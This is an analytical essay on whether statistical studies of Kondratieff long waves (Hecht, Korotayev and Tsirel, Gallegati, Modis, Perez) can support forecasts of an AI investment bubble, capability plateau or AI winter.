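# Does the Statistical Case for Long Technology Waves Support Forecasts of an AI Boom and Bust?

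## What a long wave is and which AI forecasts appeal to it

A long wave, or Kondratieff wave, is a proposed swing in economic activity that lasts roughly 40 to 60 years from trough to trough. In the upward half of a wave, output and investment grow faster than their long-run average, and in the downward half they grow more slowly or shrink. Most writers tie each wave to a few major technologies, such as steam power or electricity. The idea is about a century old and still controversial. In *Long Waves*, a survey of the field, Silverberg (2003) reported that economists disagree about whether long waves exist and about what would explain them if they do. Commentators nevertheless use the idea to forecast a boom in artificial intelligence followed by a bust.

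### Kondratieff and Schumpeter

The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff first set out the idea in a 1922 book on the world economy during and after the First World War, and argued it more fully in a 1925 study of prices, interest rates and output in Britain, France and the United States. *On Some Aspects of the History of Long-Wave Dynamics Research*, a history sympathetic to Kondratieff, traces earlier observations of long price swings to nineteenth-century writers such as the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who described the swings but could not explain them. Kondratieff went further and treated them as a cycle that the economy generates from within. As Silverberg explains, he saw gold discoveries, inventions, wars and bursts of building as parts of a single feedback process, even though they look like outside shocks.

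Economists in the 1920s already knew of cycles shorter than the long wave. The familiar business cycle, which lasts about seven to eleven years, is named after Clément Juglar, and in 1923 Joseph Kitchin described a cycle of three to four years in firms' inventories. Joseph Schumpeter's *Business Cycles* (1939) used a single theory, based on innovation, to explain these two cycles and the long wave, which it named after Kondratieff. Schumpeter had defined innovation strictly in *The Analysis of Economic Change* (1935), as a change in production methods that no series of tiny steps could add up to, just as adding mail-coaches never produces a railway.

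In *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, a review of the 1939 book, the American economist Simon Kuznets (1940) described how an innovation is supposed to produce a wave. Few people are able to try something new first, but once one of them succeeds, many others imitate it and banks lend to them. Spending rises well before the new products reach customers, so prices and interest rates go up. Eventually costs and prices shift so much that firms can no longer plan, opportunities in the new field run out, and innovation slows. During the adjustment that follows, new products displace old ones, borrowers repay their loans and credit contracts. The economy settles at a higher level than it started from. Speculation and error push the boom further than innovation alone would, and they can turn the adjustment into a depression. Schumpeter's cycle therefore has four phases: prosperity, recession, depression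 and revival.

Schumpeter's two volumes contain no combined chronology of the waves, so Kuznets compiled one, and Schumpeter checked it and suggested a few changes. The table follows Kuznets's chronology for the first three waves. The third had not ended when he wrote, so its end date and the whole fourth row use the dates that later writers usually give.

| Wave | Dates | Prosperity phase | Leading technologies |
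|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1787–1842 | 1787–1800 | Cotton textiles, iron, steam power |
| Second | 1842–1897 | 1843–1857 | Railways |
| Third | 1897 to about 1940 | 1898–1911 | Electricity, motor cars |
| Fourth | About 1940 to the 1990s | 1950s and 1960s | Aircraft, electronics, computers |

The dates depend on which country is studied and where a wave is taken to begin. Kuznets took the dates of the first two waves from Schumpeter's discussion of Britain and the dates of the third from his discussion of the United States. Schumpeter also counted each wave from the start of its prosperity phase, when activity rises above normal, so his boundaries fall some years later than those of writers who count from trough to trough.

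Later researchers drew from Schumpeter's work the further hypothesis that basic innovations arrive in clusters about fifty years apart. A basic innovation is the first commercial use of a technology that opens a new industry or transforms an old one. Silverberg doubts that Schumpeter would have agreed. A swarm of imitators around one radical innovation differs from several unrelated radical innovations arriving together, and Schumpeter never required such a cluster to start a wave.

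### Trends, cycles and chance

The evidence for long waves comes mostly from time series, which are measurements of one quantity at regular dates, such as the price of wheat in each year since 1790. The trend of a series is its long-run direction, which is upward for output per person in rich countries. A cycle is a repeated rise and fall around that trend. Schumpeter's 1935 definition of a cycle required that values (or their rates of change) recur and that the ups and downs of different series are associated. He described the recurrence as "irregular", so the intervals need not be equal.

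To find a cycle in a growing series, a researcher first has to remove the trend, a step called detrending. Kondratieff did this before he looked for his waves. Researchers can't observe the trend directly, so they have to estimate it, and different estimates leave different waves.

Chance can also produce something that looks like a wave. If you toss a coin once a year for 200 years, adding one to a running total for heads and subtracting one for tails, the total will often stay above or below its starting point for decades. A plot of it will appear to show long booms and slumps. Statisticians call such a series a random walk, in which each year's value is last year's plus a random change, so the effect of each change never fades. No mechanism drives the swings, and past swings don't help to predict the next one. Silverberg compares the hunt for long waves with gamblers who read cycles into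 the spins of a roulette wheel, though he adds that a neat pattern is no reason to dismiss a hypothesis without examining it.

A null hypothesis is the explanation a test assumes in order to check whether the data would be surprising if it were true. For long waves, a natural null hypothesis is that the record contains only a trend and random shocks. Long swings in a graph are not evidence against it, because a random walk also produces them. Evidence for a cycle would have to be a regularity that random shocks rarely produce, and two centuries of annual data are long enough for only about four waves in which to look for one.

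### Three claims about waves

"Long waves exist" can mean at least three things, and writers slide easily between them.

The weakest claim is that long swings occur, meaning that economies go through decades of fast growth and decades of slow growth. Rich countries, for example, grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s and more slowly afterwards. Someone can accept this and still think that each swing had its own causes, such as a war or an oil shock. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whom Silverberg describes as a pronounced sceptic about long waves, took this view in dividing capitalist development into phases.

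A stronger claim is that the swings are recurrent, meaning that they repeat in a similar form because a similar mechanism lies behind each, but at no fixed interval. Francisco Louçã makes this claim in an essay for BBVA OpenMind. Following the economist Chris Freeman, he argues that new technologies and social institutions fall out of step with each other, and that long phases of adjustment or crisis mark each age of modern growth. Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions, the one most often applied to AI, is another example. If such a claim is true, a forecaster can use it to predict what tends to come next, but not whether that will take two years or fifteen.

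The strongest claim, and the only one that yields dates, is that the waves are periodic, repeating at a roughly constant interval. Schumpeter's first two waves each lasted 55 years. Adding 55 years at a time to 1897 gives new waves in 1952, 2007 and 2062. Prosperity took up the first 14 or 15 years of the early waves, so the 2007 wave's prosperity would have ended in about 2021, before most of the AI investment boom. Counting from 1940, where later writers usually end the third wave, moves every date 12 years earlier. Anyone can check a periodic forecast against events, but its dates are no better than the starting point and interval used to calculate them.

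In passages that Silverberg quotes, Schumpeter wrote that nothing in his model pointed to a constant period, and that a cycle's length would depend on the particular innovation and on the industry and finance of the time. He also thought it unjustified to deny a phenomenon because it failed "certain arbitrary standards of regularity". Yet he went on to say that every Kondratieff wave contains six Juglar cycles and every Juglar contains three Kitchin cycles, in each case, not just on average. Kuznets pointed out that the theory gave no reason to expect this and, if anything, should have led Schumpeter to expect irregular numbers. Silverberg objects that Schumpeter's position is so flexible that it is unclear what evidence could count against the model.

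Each claim includes the weaker ones, but evidence for a weaker claim does not carry over to the stronger ones. A graph of two long booms is evidence that long swings occur, but it is little evidence that they share a mechanism and almost none for any predicted date.

### From waves to forecasts about AI

Natale Labia's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026) is a typical example of the argument. Labia is chief economist of an investment firm, and the South African outlet Daily Maverick published the piece as opinion on 30 September 2026. Labia begins with Kondratieff's swings of roughly 50 years, which run from expansion to mania, then to crisis and depression, and back to boom. Labia then describes the AI investment boom as a late-stage mania, citing record borrowing, circular earnings, soaring valuations and rising interest rates as signs. Earnings are circular when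 companies book revenue from customers whose purchases they helped to finance.

Silverberg reports that historians now attribute Kondratieff's execution less to his theory of long waves than to his support for agriculture and markets in Soviet planning. Labia links the execution, which Stalin ordered in 1938, to the theory itself. In Labia's account, Marxists considered it heresy to claim that capitalism keeps renewing itself.

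Labia's argument has two separable parts. Heavy borrowing and high valuations are reasons to worry about any boom, whether or not Kondratieff was right. The long wave adds the suggestion that mania is a stage followed by a known next stage. That suggestion is about recurrence, but "about to break" is a claim about timing, and the 50-year interval is the only part of the wave idea that could support it. Labia's earlier column shows how hard it is to identify the stages as they happen. *The Great Rotation* (2026), published that February, described the AI mania as already settling, as investors began to rethink which companies would profit from the technology.

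Labia forecasts a financial reckoning, but people who talk of an AI "crash" often also mean a capability plateau or an AI winter, which are different events. A bust is a large, lasting fall in the share prices of AI companies or in investment in AI, and forecasters need to specify which. A capability plateau is a long halt or marked slowdown in what the best AI systems can do. An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply.

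A bust can happen even while a technology keeps improving, because investors can overpay for it. Competition may pass the gains to customers, or borrowing costs may rise before revenue arrives. Jared Bernstein, a former White House economic adviser, takes roughly this view in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a recorded conversation between economists. He calls AI "probably a bubble" but also expects it to raise productivity, perhaps transformationally. In Schumpeter's theory, too, the downturn comes partly because the new products work and push older ones out of the market.

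AI progress could also stall without a bust. If the best systems stopped improving tomorrow, companies could spend years putting existing ones to use, and developers' profits might even rise as they spent less on training new models. A plateau would hurt share prices mainly to the extent that those prices reflected expectations of further progress.

A fall in share prices would make money scarcer, but it need not cause an AI winter, because governments, universities and companies with other sources of income can keep supporting research. One blogger, Carlos Fenollosa, believes that AI companies are overvalued but expects nothing worse than an "AI autumn" if the bubble bursts. He connects the two earlier winters with a history of predictions that human-level AI was a few years away. A winter could also happen without a bust, for instance if public funders withdrew from a field with few listed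 companies. It would not require a plateau either, since a smaller group of researchers might keep making progress that few people noticed.

### What a useful forecast has to do

A forecast has predictive power if it does better than a simple baseline, such as a constant yearly chance. The baseline usually comes from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases. Suppose busts in some class of technologies come once a decade on average. The baseline then gives each year a 10 per cent chance of a bust. Anyone who predicts a bust "within ten years" will be right about 65 per cent of the time without any theory, because the chance of ten years without a bust is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

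To beat the baseline, a wave theorist has to identify years when a bust is more likely, and picking the wrong years worsens the score. One standard measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between each stated probability and the result (1 for a bust, 0 for none) and adds up the squares, so lower totals are better. Over a decade with exactly one bust, a flat forecast of 10 per cent a year scores 0.90. A theorist who gives 30 per cent to each of three years and 2 per cent to each of the other seven scores 0.67 if the bust falls in one of the three years and 1.23 if it doesn't. To beat the flat forecast in the long run, the theorist has to pick the right three years in about six decades out of ten, twice as often as would happen by chance.

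Forecasting methods should also be judged on their false alarms, which are common in financial commentary. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026), published after AI shares had fallen that autumn, describes a study by economists at Cambridge and London Business School. They used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculative excess. Their index put the probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026 at 97 per cent, against 94 per cent for the period before the dot-com crash. The economists also found that financial writers habitually "cry wolf", with constant warnings that later prove overblown. Even if the 97 per cent figure is correct, it does not show when the bubble will burst. But the index is based on the intensity of press coverage and does not assume a fifty-year cycle, so a long-wave forecast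 has to improve on indicators of this kind as well as on a constant yearly chance.

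## The view that a regular cycle of about fifty years exists

The main argument that long waves are periodic is that researchers working separately, with different records and methods, have found periods of roughly fifty years. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) lists several who did so before Kondratieff or at about the same time. The Dutch economists Jacob van Gelderen and Sam de Wolff described long waves in 1913 and 1924, and William Beveridge found a 54-year cycle in wheat prices. Kondratieff knew none of this work when he made his own discovery.

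### How Kondratieff found his waves

Kondratieff dated the turning points of 25 annual series from England, France, the United States, Germany and the world. The series covered prices, wages, interest rates, foreign trade, bank deposits and quantities of goods such as coal and iron. In *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, Hecht (2023, in print 2025) reconstructed Kondratieff's procedure and reran the calculations.

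Kondratieff began by fitting a smooth curve to a whole series by least squares. He used a straight line for some series and a curve with one or two bends for others. His trend for English wholesale prices from 1780 to 1914 was 139.00 − 1.113t − 0.0028t² + 0.00020t³, where t counts years. He published such equations for only 13 of the 25 series.

He then subtracted the trend from the data, which left the residuals, the amounts by which each year lay above or below the curve. Next he replaced each residual with the average of nine years, the year itself and the four on either side. Ordinary business cycles last about nine years, so their good and bad years largely cancel out in such an average and slower movements remain. (His colleague Eugen Slutsky soon proved that a moving average of random numbers can also look like a cycle.)

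Kondratieff's last step was to date the peaks and troughs. He regarded the smoothed residuals as the best evidence for long waves, yet he took his published dates from the highs and lows of the raw data. The choice matters most in the early nineteenth century. Using the residuals instead moves the peak in English prices from 1814 to 1803 and the next trough from 1849 to 1830.

The published dates for English prices show how Kondratieff arrived at fifty years. The troughs of 1789, 1849 and 1896 are 60 and 47 years apart, and the peaks of 1814, 1873 and 1920 are 59 and 47 years apart. Hecht averages these four intervals to get 53.3 years, and the same calculation across Kondratieff's series gives 47.9. Kondratieff's general chronology has upswings from about 1790 to 1810–17, from 1844–51 to 1870–75 and from 1890–96 to 1914–20, with downswings between them.

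### Hecht's estimates

To avoid fixing the trend in advance, Hecht used an unobserved components model, which estimates the trend and the cycles together. In its simplest form the model is

y = μ + ψ + ε,

where y is the observed value, μ the trend, ψ the cycle and ε random noise. The trend's level and slope can change from year to year. Hecht included a short, an intermediate and a long cycle, and the software estimated the length of each.

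The cycle part of the model, ψ, behaves like the height of a point above or below the centre of a circle as the point moves around it. Each year the point turns through a fixed angle λ, so a full circuit takes 2π/λ years. An angle of 7.2 degrees would give a fifty-year cycle. Each year the model also multiplies the point's distance from the centre by a damping factor, ρ, between 0 and 1, and adds a small random shock. A wave never fades if ρ is 1, but if ρ is well below 1, it dies out unless new shocks revive it.

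| Series | Years per cycle, from Kondratieff's dates | Years per cycle, from Hecht's model | Damping factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale prices, England | 53.3 | 58.9 | 0.9998 |
| Wholesale prices, France | 47.0 | 60.9 | 0.9847 |
| Wholesale prices, United States | 53.0 | 56.1 | 1.0000 |
| Government bonds, England | 52.8 | 58.8 | 1.0000 |
| Government bonds, France | 51.3 | 58.9 | 0.9997 |
| Cotton workers' wages, England | 47.8 | 43.6 | 1.0000 |
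| Farm workers' wages, England | 50.8 | 55.5 | 0.9885 |
| Foreign trade, England | 53.5 | 55.1 | 0.9998 |
| Foreign trade, France | 48.0 | 49.6 | 0.9963 |
| Coal output per person, England | 42.0 | 54.1 | 1.0000 |
| Coal consumption per person, France | 44.0 | 47.4 | 1.0000 |
| Cast iron output per person, England | 43.0 | 39.1 | 0.9844 |
| Lead output per person, England | 44.0 | 40.6 | 1.0000 |
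| Savings deposits, France | 48.0 | 43.0 | 0.9873 |
| Coal miners' wages, France | 46.0 | 41.2 | 1.0000 |

Hecht gets a mean period of 49.3 years by averaging related series first and then averaging the groups. A simple mean of the fifteen model estimates is 50.9 years. Both figures fit Kondratieff's estimate well, but the individual periods run from 39 to 61 years, which is hard to reconcile with a single cycle driving the whole economy. If English prices and cast iron output started in step and kept to their estimated periods, they would be in opposite phases after about 58 years. Some of the records are also very short for estimating cycles this long. The French price series covers 68 years, hardly more than one of the 61-year cycles that the model finds in it.

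The damping factor for English prices is 0.9998, which means the wave keeps about 99 per cent of its size over a full cycle. Cast iron has the lowest factor, but its wave still keeps more than half. Hecht concludes that the economy generates the waves itself, as Kondratieff believed, and that they don't need outside shocks to keep going. The factors are good evidence that the fitted waves persist through the record, but they don't show what causes the waves. A model of monthly temperatures would also have a damping factor close to 1, although the sun drives the seasons from outside.

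Hecht also looked for waves before the industrial revolution, in a Bank of England series of wholesale prices from 1661 to 1790. The components model and a fitted trend both gave an average of 49.3 years, and a spectral method gave 58.0. Hecht counts only about one and a half long cycles in this series. English wheat prices from 1600 to 1790 did not support a fifty-year cycle. The turning points were 32 to 39 years apart on average, depending on the method, and the components model's direct estimate of the period was 16.1 years. Hecht attributes this result to the volatility of wheat prices.

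### The growth of world output

Prices rose almost without a break after the Second World War, so the old pattern became hard to see in them. But a wave that affected the whole economy should still appear in output. Korotayev and Tsirel used spectral analysis to look for one in annual world GDP growth from 1871 to 2007. This method treats a series as a sum of regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each length accounts for. A cycle appears as a peak in the resulting spectrum.

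They found a peak at 52 to 53 years, but in the unaltered data it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation and was not statistically significant. A cycle of 13 to 15 years stood out more clearly, but they suspected it reflected the spacing of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. They first replaced the growth rates for 1914–19 and 1939–46 with the average rate for each period. The long cycle's share rose to no more than 8 per cent and was still not statistically significant.

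Korotayev and Tsirel then replaced the growth rate for every year from 1914 to 1946, once with that period's average of 1.5 per cent and once with the 3.2 per cent average for the whole record. With these changes, the long cycle dominated the spectrum and the 13-to-15-year cycle disappeared. The long cycle's significance level was 6 to 7 per cent, meaning that chance would produce a peak that high about once in fifteen tries. There was a second peak at a little over 17 years, almost exactly a third of the long cycle's length. A repeating wave that is not a pure sine wave contains faster waves, called harmonics, that fit a whole number of times into its period, so they treated the two peaks as parts of one wave. Together the peaks had a significance level of 4 to 5 per cent, just inside the usual 5 per cent limit, and accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

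The argument for replacing the war years is that wars can hide a regular economic cycle. But the replacement removes 33 of the 137 years, including the Great Depression, and the result is significant only with both the replacement and the harmonic. The wave is also small, adding or subtracting about half a percentage point of growth, a sixth of the average rate. Based on the fitted curve, the 2008 crisis could have been either the start of a downswing or a dip within an upswing.

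Korotayev and Tsirel offer simpler evidence that does not require replacing any years in the data. They divided the record at the usual turning points and averaged growth in each phase.

| Phase | Years | Average growth of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Downswing | 1876–1894 | 1.68% |
| Upswing | 1895–1913 | 2.57% |
| Downswing | 1914–1946 | 1.50% |
| Upswing | 1947–1973 | 4.84% |
| Downswing | 1974–1991 | 3.05% |
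| Upswing | 1992–2007 | 3.49% |

Growth was faster in every upswing than in the downswings next to it, and moving the contested boundaries did not change that. But the phases lasted between 16 and 33 years, so the table is better evidence for alternating long swings than for a cycle of fixed length.

### Waves that can change length

Wavelet analysis allows analysts to keep the war years in the data. Spectral analysis fits waves that stay the same throughout the record, so one violent decade affects the whole result. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation that the analyst stretches to different lengths and moves along the series, so a disturbance in 1917 mainly affects the estimates for nearby years. This method also allows the waves to vary in length and height, and the analyst does not need to remove a trend first.

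Gallegati, in *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, applied wavelet analysis to wholesale prices in France, Britain and the United States from 1791 to 2012. The method separates price movements into bands of 2 to 4 years, 4 to 8 years, and so on up to 32 to 64 years. Gallegati treated the 32-to-64-year band as the long wave. When movements longer than 64 years are excluded, this band accounted for the largest share of the variation in British and American prices. In France, the 16-to-32-year band accounted for slightly more.

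Gallegati's turning points up to 1920 are close to Kondratieff's. American prices peaked in 1813, 1870 and 1919, and British prices in 1812, 1870 and 1919. The method also detects waves after 1945, which rising prices otherwise obscure. But the later waves are much shorter. The next American peaks came in 1954 and 1985, so the intervals between peaks shrank from 57 years to 49, 35 and 31. A forecaster who added fifty years to the 1919 peak would have expected the next peak in 1969, but Gallegati dates an American trough to that year.

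For world GDP growth, Gallegati found troughs in 1885, 1944 and 1987, at intervals of 59 and 43 years. The overall pattern resembles the one Korotayev and Tsirel obtained, although Gallegati did not replace the data for any years. Gallegati stresses that the price waves show no regularity in length or height, and that waves in prices and output do not coincide. The average of about 48 years is simply the middle of the band of cycle lengths chosen for the analysis. The wavelet results therefore strengthen the case that long swings recur, but they are evidence against a constant interval.

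### Energy and other physical measures

Some supporters of a regular cycle think physical quantities are better evidence for it than the indicators economists have used. Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, argued this in *On a Fifty Years Pulsation in Human Affairs* (1983). The forecasting consultant Theodore Modis argues that inflation and speculation can change a price without any change in the thing being priced, whereas a unit of energy is always the same.

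Modis (2024), in *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, updated this line of work with data up to about 2015. He fitted a single S-shaped growth curve to American energy consumption since 1850 and divided the data by it. Consumption swung as much as 20 per cent above and below the curve. Modis compared the swings with a smooth 56-year wave and found a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.79 for American electricity and 0.72 for world energy use per person. The wave accounts for between 39 and 62 per cent of the variation across the three series, calculated by squaring the correlations.

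Modis reports similar waves in about a dozen other records. Homicides in the United States have the highest correlation, 0.87, though with a wave of 54 years. Major Atlantic hurricanes have a correlation of 0.75. British wholesale prices, part of the original evidence for the long wave, have a correlation of only 0.29 even after heavy smoothing. The breadth of the list is meant to support the cycle, but a method that finds nearly the same wave in hurricanes, homicides and the share of Nobel prizes won by women may find one in almost any record that moves slowly. Modis describes the confidence levels as poor by scientific standards. He also notes that American energy use has departed from the wave since 1990 and that the cycle may be getting shorter and weaker.

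### Technologies that replace one another

A separate argument starts from how technologies spread. A new system usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit. If F is the fraction of the limit reached at time t, the standard S-curve, called the logistic, is

ln(F/(1 − F)) = b(t − t₀).

Here b measures the speed of growth, and t₀ is the midpoint, when F is one half and growth is fastest. Growth from 10 to 90 per cent of the limit takes 4.39/b years. On a suitable scale the curve becomes a straight line, so analysts can compare systems as different as canals and cars. They can also use the equation when one technology replaces another in a market, with F as the new technology's share.

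In *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (1991) fitted such curves to American transport networks. Canals grew fastest in 1836, railways in 1891 and paved roads in 1946, at intervals of 55 years. They found a similar rhythm in American energy. Feed for working animals supplied its largest share in the 1870s, coal around 1920 and oil in the early 1970s. At those times oil, natural gas and nuclear power, respectively, passed 1 per cent of the market. Energy prices were also unusually volatile in the same periods.

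Grubler and Nakicenovic's work is probably the most attractive evidence for a regular cycle, because it connects the timing to identifiable changes in the economy. They suggest that the technologies of an era depend on one another and therefore reach their limits together. Railway networks in most of the industrial countries they studied stopped growing in the 1920s, even though some countries had started building theirs decades after others. The researchers found that the dates when technologies stopped spreading were much closer together than the dates when they began.

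The exact 55-year spacing nevertheless rests on three networks in one country, which provide two intervals. When Grubler and Nakicenovic grouped technologies internationally, the groups reached their limits around 1865, 1930 and 1995, 65 years apart. Technologies also don't spread at a standard speed. In a sample of 265 American cases, spreading from 10 to 90 per cent took 41 years on average, with a standard deviation of 42, and the most common duration was only 15 to 30 years. Grubler and Nakicenovic did not try to establish what causes the pattern.

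### What could fix the length

A pattern seen three or four times is more credible if a known mechanism keeps it regular. According to Korotayev and Tsirel, Kondratieff explained the cycle mainly by capital investment. Railways, bridges and large buildings last for decades, so a burst of construction should lead to a burst of replacement when they wear out. This would produce a regular cycle only if the assets had nearly equal lifetimes. Suppose they last 50 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If lifetimes are independent, the standard deviation of replacement dates grows to 14 years in the second round and 17 in the third. By then the middle two-thirds of the work would be spread over about 35 years, and little of the original burst would remain.

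The American engineer Jay Forrester proposed a feedback loop that could renew the wave. Factories that make machines also need machines, so when demand for equipment rises, they order more equipment themselves, which raises demand further until the economy has built too much. This could produce repeated booms even if assets were not all the same age. But the length of each cycle would depend on how long equipment lasts and how quickly firms order and build it, and there is no reason for those to have stayed the same since 1790.

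The infrastructure explanation has a similar weakness. If each wave lasts as long as a country takes to build and fill its main network, its length depends on the network. Grubler and Nakicenovic found that railways took about seven decades to spread, while diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam in about fifteen years. A succession of networks could produce waves of a few decades each, but nothing in the explanation requires every wave to last 55 years.

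Generations are a better candidate, because the length of a human life does not depend on technology. Tessaleno Devezas and James Corredine built a model in which the length of a generation and the speed of learning produce a cycle of 50 to 60 years. The physicist Simon van der Meer suggested to Modis that each person is active in society for about 56 years and so acts as a fixed delay in the response to change. Such a delay could set the cycle's approximate length but not its dates. People are born every year, so some event would have to synchronize a whole society, and later events would have to leave that timing undisturbed. Longer lives should also have lengthened the cycle since the nineteenth century, but Modis, Korotayev and Tsirel all see possible signs that it has shortened.

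Only a regular cycle outside the economy would fix both the length and the dates of the waves. Modis suggests one, though only as a possibility. The sun, moon and earth return to nearly the same arrangement every 56 years, which might affect the climate. Korotayev and Tsirel's account of the world wars would fit such a cycle surprisingly well. They suggest that the First World War pushed part of an upswing into the 1920s, and that the wave was back on its original schedule by the 1940s. A wave that depended on capital wearing out or networks being completed would have no fixed dates to return to, so it would have stayed late. But an astronomical cause would contradict Kondratieff's central claim that capitalism itself generates the waves.

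## The view that technological revolutions repeat a sequence without a fixed length

Supporters of a regular cycle have found a pattern but have not convincingly explained its length. The economic historian Carlota Perez starts with the causes of the pattern and does not assume a fixed length. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) argues that five technological revolutions since 1771 have gone through the same stages in the same order, though at different speeds.

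### From long waves to great surges

Perez used to work with long waves but stopped, partly because of the 1920s. The usual chronology puts that decade in the downswing of the third wave. But Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, points out that the United States had high growth and a financial boom then, and that most of the technologies behind the prosperity after 1945 were already spreading. She therefore traced how far each group of related technologies had spread instead of tracking GDP.

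She calls the result a great surge of development, meaning the whole process by which a technological revolution spreads through an economy and changes the society around it. A surge contains two periods of prosperity, one during a bubble and a sounder one after the crash, so it does not correspond to one upswing and one downswing in output. The first half, installation, runs from an initiating event to the crash. The second half, deployment, follows a recession and a period of institutional change. Perez's 2015 chronology has these main events:

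| Start | Initiating event | Bubble | Recession | Later prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Arkwright's cotton mill | Canals | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" |
| 1829 | The *Rocket* steam locomotive | Railways | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant | London-funded building in Argentina, Australia and the United States | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
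| 1908 | Ford's Model T | Cars, housing, radio, aviation and electricity | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war golden age |
| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | Internet in the 1990s, finance and housing in the 2000s | 2000–03, and again from 2008 | Not yet |

Perez calls the dating of surges "inevitably fuzzy". By her account, they have lasted from less than 40 years to more than 60, and the recessions in the middle have lasted from 2 to 13 years. *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*, a strategy+business article about her work, puts the longest of these crisis periods at 17 years.

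### Why each stage leads to the next

Perez (2004), in *Finance and technical change*, starts her explanation of the sequence with the end of the previous revolution. Once a set of technologies is well established, infrastructure, suppliers, training, regulations and habits favour new products that fit them. When most homes had electricity and people were used to refrigerators and radios, manufacturers could easily introduce washing machines and freezers. Products that didn't fit remained marginal. The first integrated circuits, for example, went into hearing aids and military equipment.

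Perez uses the term techno-economic paradigm for the shared idea of best practice that develops around a revolution. The paradigm's advantages make it hard for another revolution to start until the current one runs short of profitable opportunities. This is her answer to Kuznets, who asked Schumpeter why bold entrepreneurs should appear in bunches. Their chances of success change over time, though such people may always be equally common.

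Established industries still earn profits but have fewer and fewer good ways to invest them. The money accumulates with financiers, who look elsewhere for returns. Some lend abroad, as British investors did in the 1820s and 1830s when they lent to American states for canals. Others back entrepreneurs whose ideas don't fit the existing paradigm.

Investors move into new technologies before established manufacturers do because they have less to lose. A manufacturer has put money and years of learning into equipment, staff, suppliers and customers that suit the old methods. An investor mainly has beliefs about what makes money, which are fairly easy to abandon. But experience can mislead investors too. J. P. Morgan took a risk on Thomas Edison in 1878, yet at the height of his power he turned Henry Ford away because he thought cars were toys for the rich. Perez therefore expects the first backers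 of a revolution to be family, friends and venture capitalists, not leading bankers.

High early profits attract imitators, and after a decade or two investors think they have a formula for making money. In the 1790s a canal between any two rivers looked profitable, and in the 1840s so did a railway between any two cities. Investors then need only be daring and no longer have to understand the technology. The new industries are still too small to absorb all the money, so much of it goes into excess infrastructure, property and financial schemes.

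Perez argues in her 2002 book, in passages reproduced by the technology newsletter Stratechery, that two imbalances make the boom unsustainable. Share prices diverge from real values, and income becomes so concentrated that too few people can buy what the new industries could produce. The crash wipes out paper wealth but leaves the infrastructure and some firms large enough to lead the next period of growth.

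Institutions lag because existing laws and organizations were designed for the previous paradigm, and because governments mostly step back during installation and let investors experiment. It takes time to see what the new technologies can do. The crash and recession then create political pressure to restrain finance and widen markets through public spending or redistribution. After the Second World War, for example, governments encouraged suburban housing and built welfare states, which helped workers buy houses, cars and appliances. Established producers replace financiers as the leaders of growth until opportunities run out again.

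Silverberg objected that in earlier versions of this theory, institutions seem to do little except delay technology and then give way to it. Perez's 2002 book partly answers him by treating Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the Keynesian democracies as different ways of organizing mass production, so that politics did much to decide who benefited. The bubble is closer to an automatic stage in the theory, although in 2004 Perez left open whether a society that understood the process could bring about a technological revolution without a bubble.

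### Why supporters distrust spectral tests

Chris Freeman, who worked with Perez for many years, and Francisco Louçã took a similar position in *As Time Goes By* (2001), though they kept the term "long wave". Silverberg reports that they found the evidence from econometrics and mathematical models unsatisfactory. They still kept the idea of recurrent phases because they thought the same mechanism produced each one.

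Freeman and Louçã objected to economic history that works only with numerical series and leaves out the technologies and institutions that might explain them. They proposed "reasoned history" instead. As Perez summarizes it, this approach follows science, technology, the economy, politics and culture, each of which develops partly on its own. Growth is stronger when the five fit together. Freeman and Louçã looked for recurring changes in areas such as strikes, exceptional profits and international regulation. In a passage quoted in Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, they compare their scheme to the archaeologists' Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages.

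On this view, spectral analysis is the wrong test, because a sequence whose stages vary in length may produce no clear peak even if the theory is true. Total output is also a poor measure of a revolution's early progress. Suppose new industries make up 2 per cent of an economy and grow by 20 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. The whole economy then grows by 1.38 per cent, and ordinary variation from year to year would hide the extra 0.38 percentage points.

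Perez and Murray Leach (2022) set aside the statistical debate about long waves in *Technological Revolutions*. They had hoped to combine the historical data from earlier studies but found the data too sparse and disputed. Even specialists in a single industry or a short period had reached conflicting conclusions.

The argument about varying lengths is correct, but it also means that finding a fifty-year cycle would not support Perez's theory, just as failing to find one does not count against it. Her theory is still measurable because, as Nuvolari notes, it connects technological change to major financial crises, which researchers can compare with data on investment and the spread of technologies.

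### What Perez says about AI

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that AI belongs to the fifth technological revolution, in information and communications technology (ICT), which began with the microprocessor. She accepts that AI will transform or eliminate many industries, but she defines a technological revolution as a group of closely connected innovations, generally with a cheap input that almost every industry uses and a new infrastructure. AI depends on the internet and powerful microprocessors, and like them it mechanizes mental work. She thinks it could be the ICT revolution's third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet.

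Her main comparison is with plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production and spread to every industry from textiles to construction. Electricity changed factories, cities and homes, but Perez likewise assigns it to an existing revolution, the age of steel, because electrical equipment and long-distance cables depended on cheap steel. A new technology can also be a forerunner, as Bessemer steel was when it improved railways and ships in the 1860s, before steel became central to the third revolution. AI might similarly help to start a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials.

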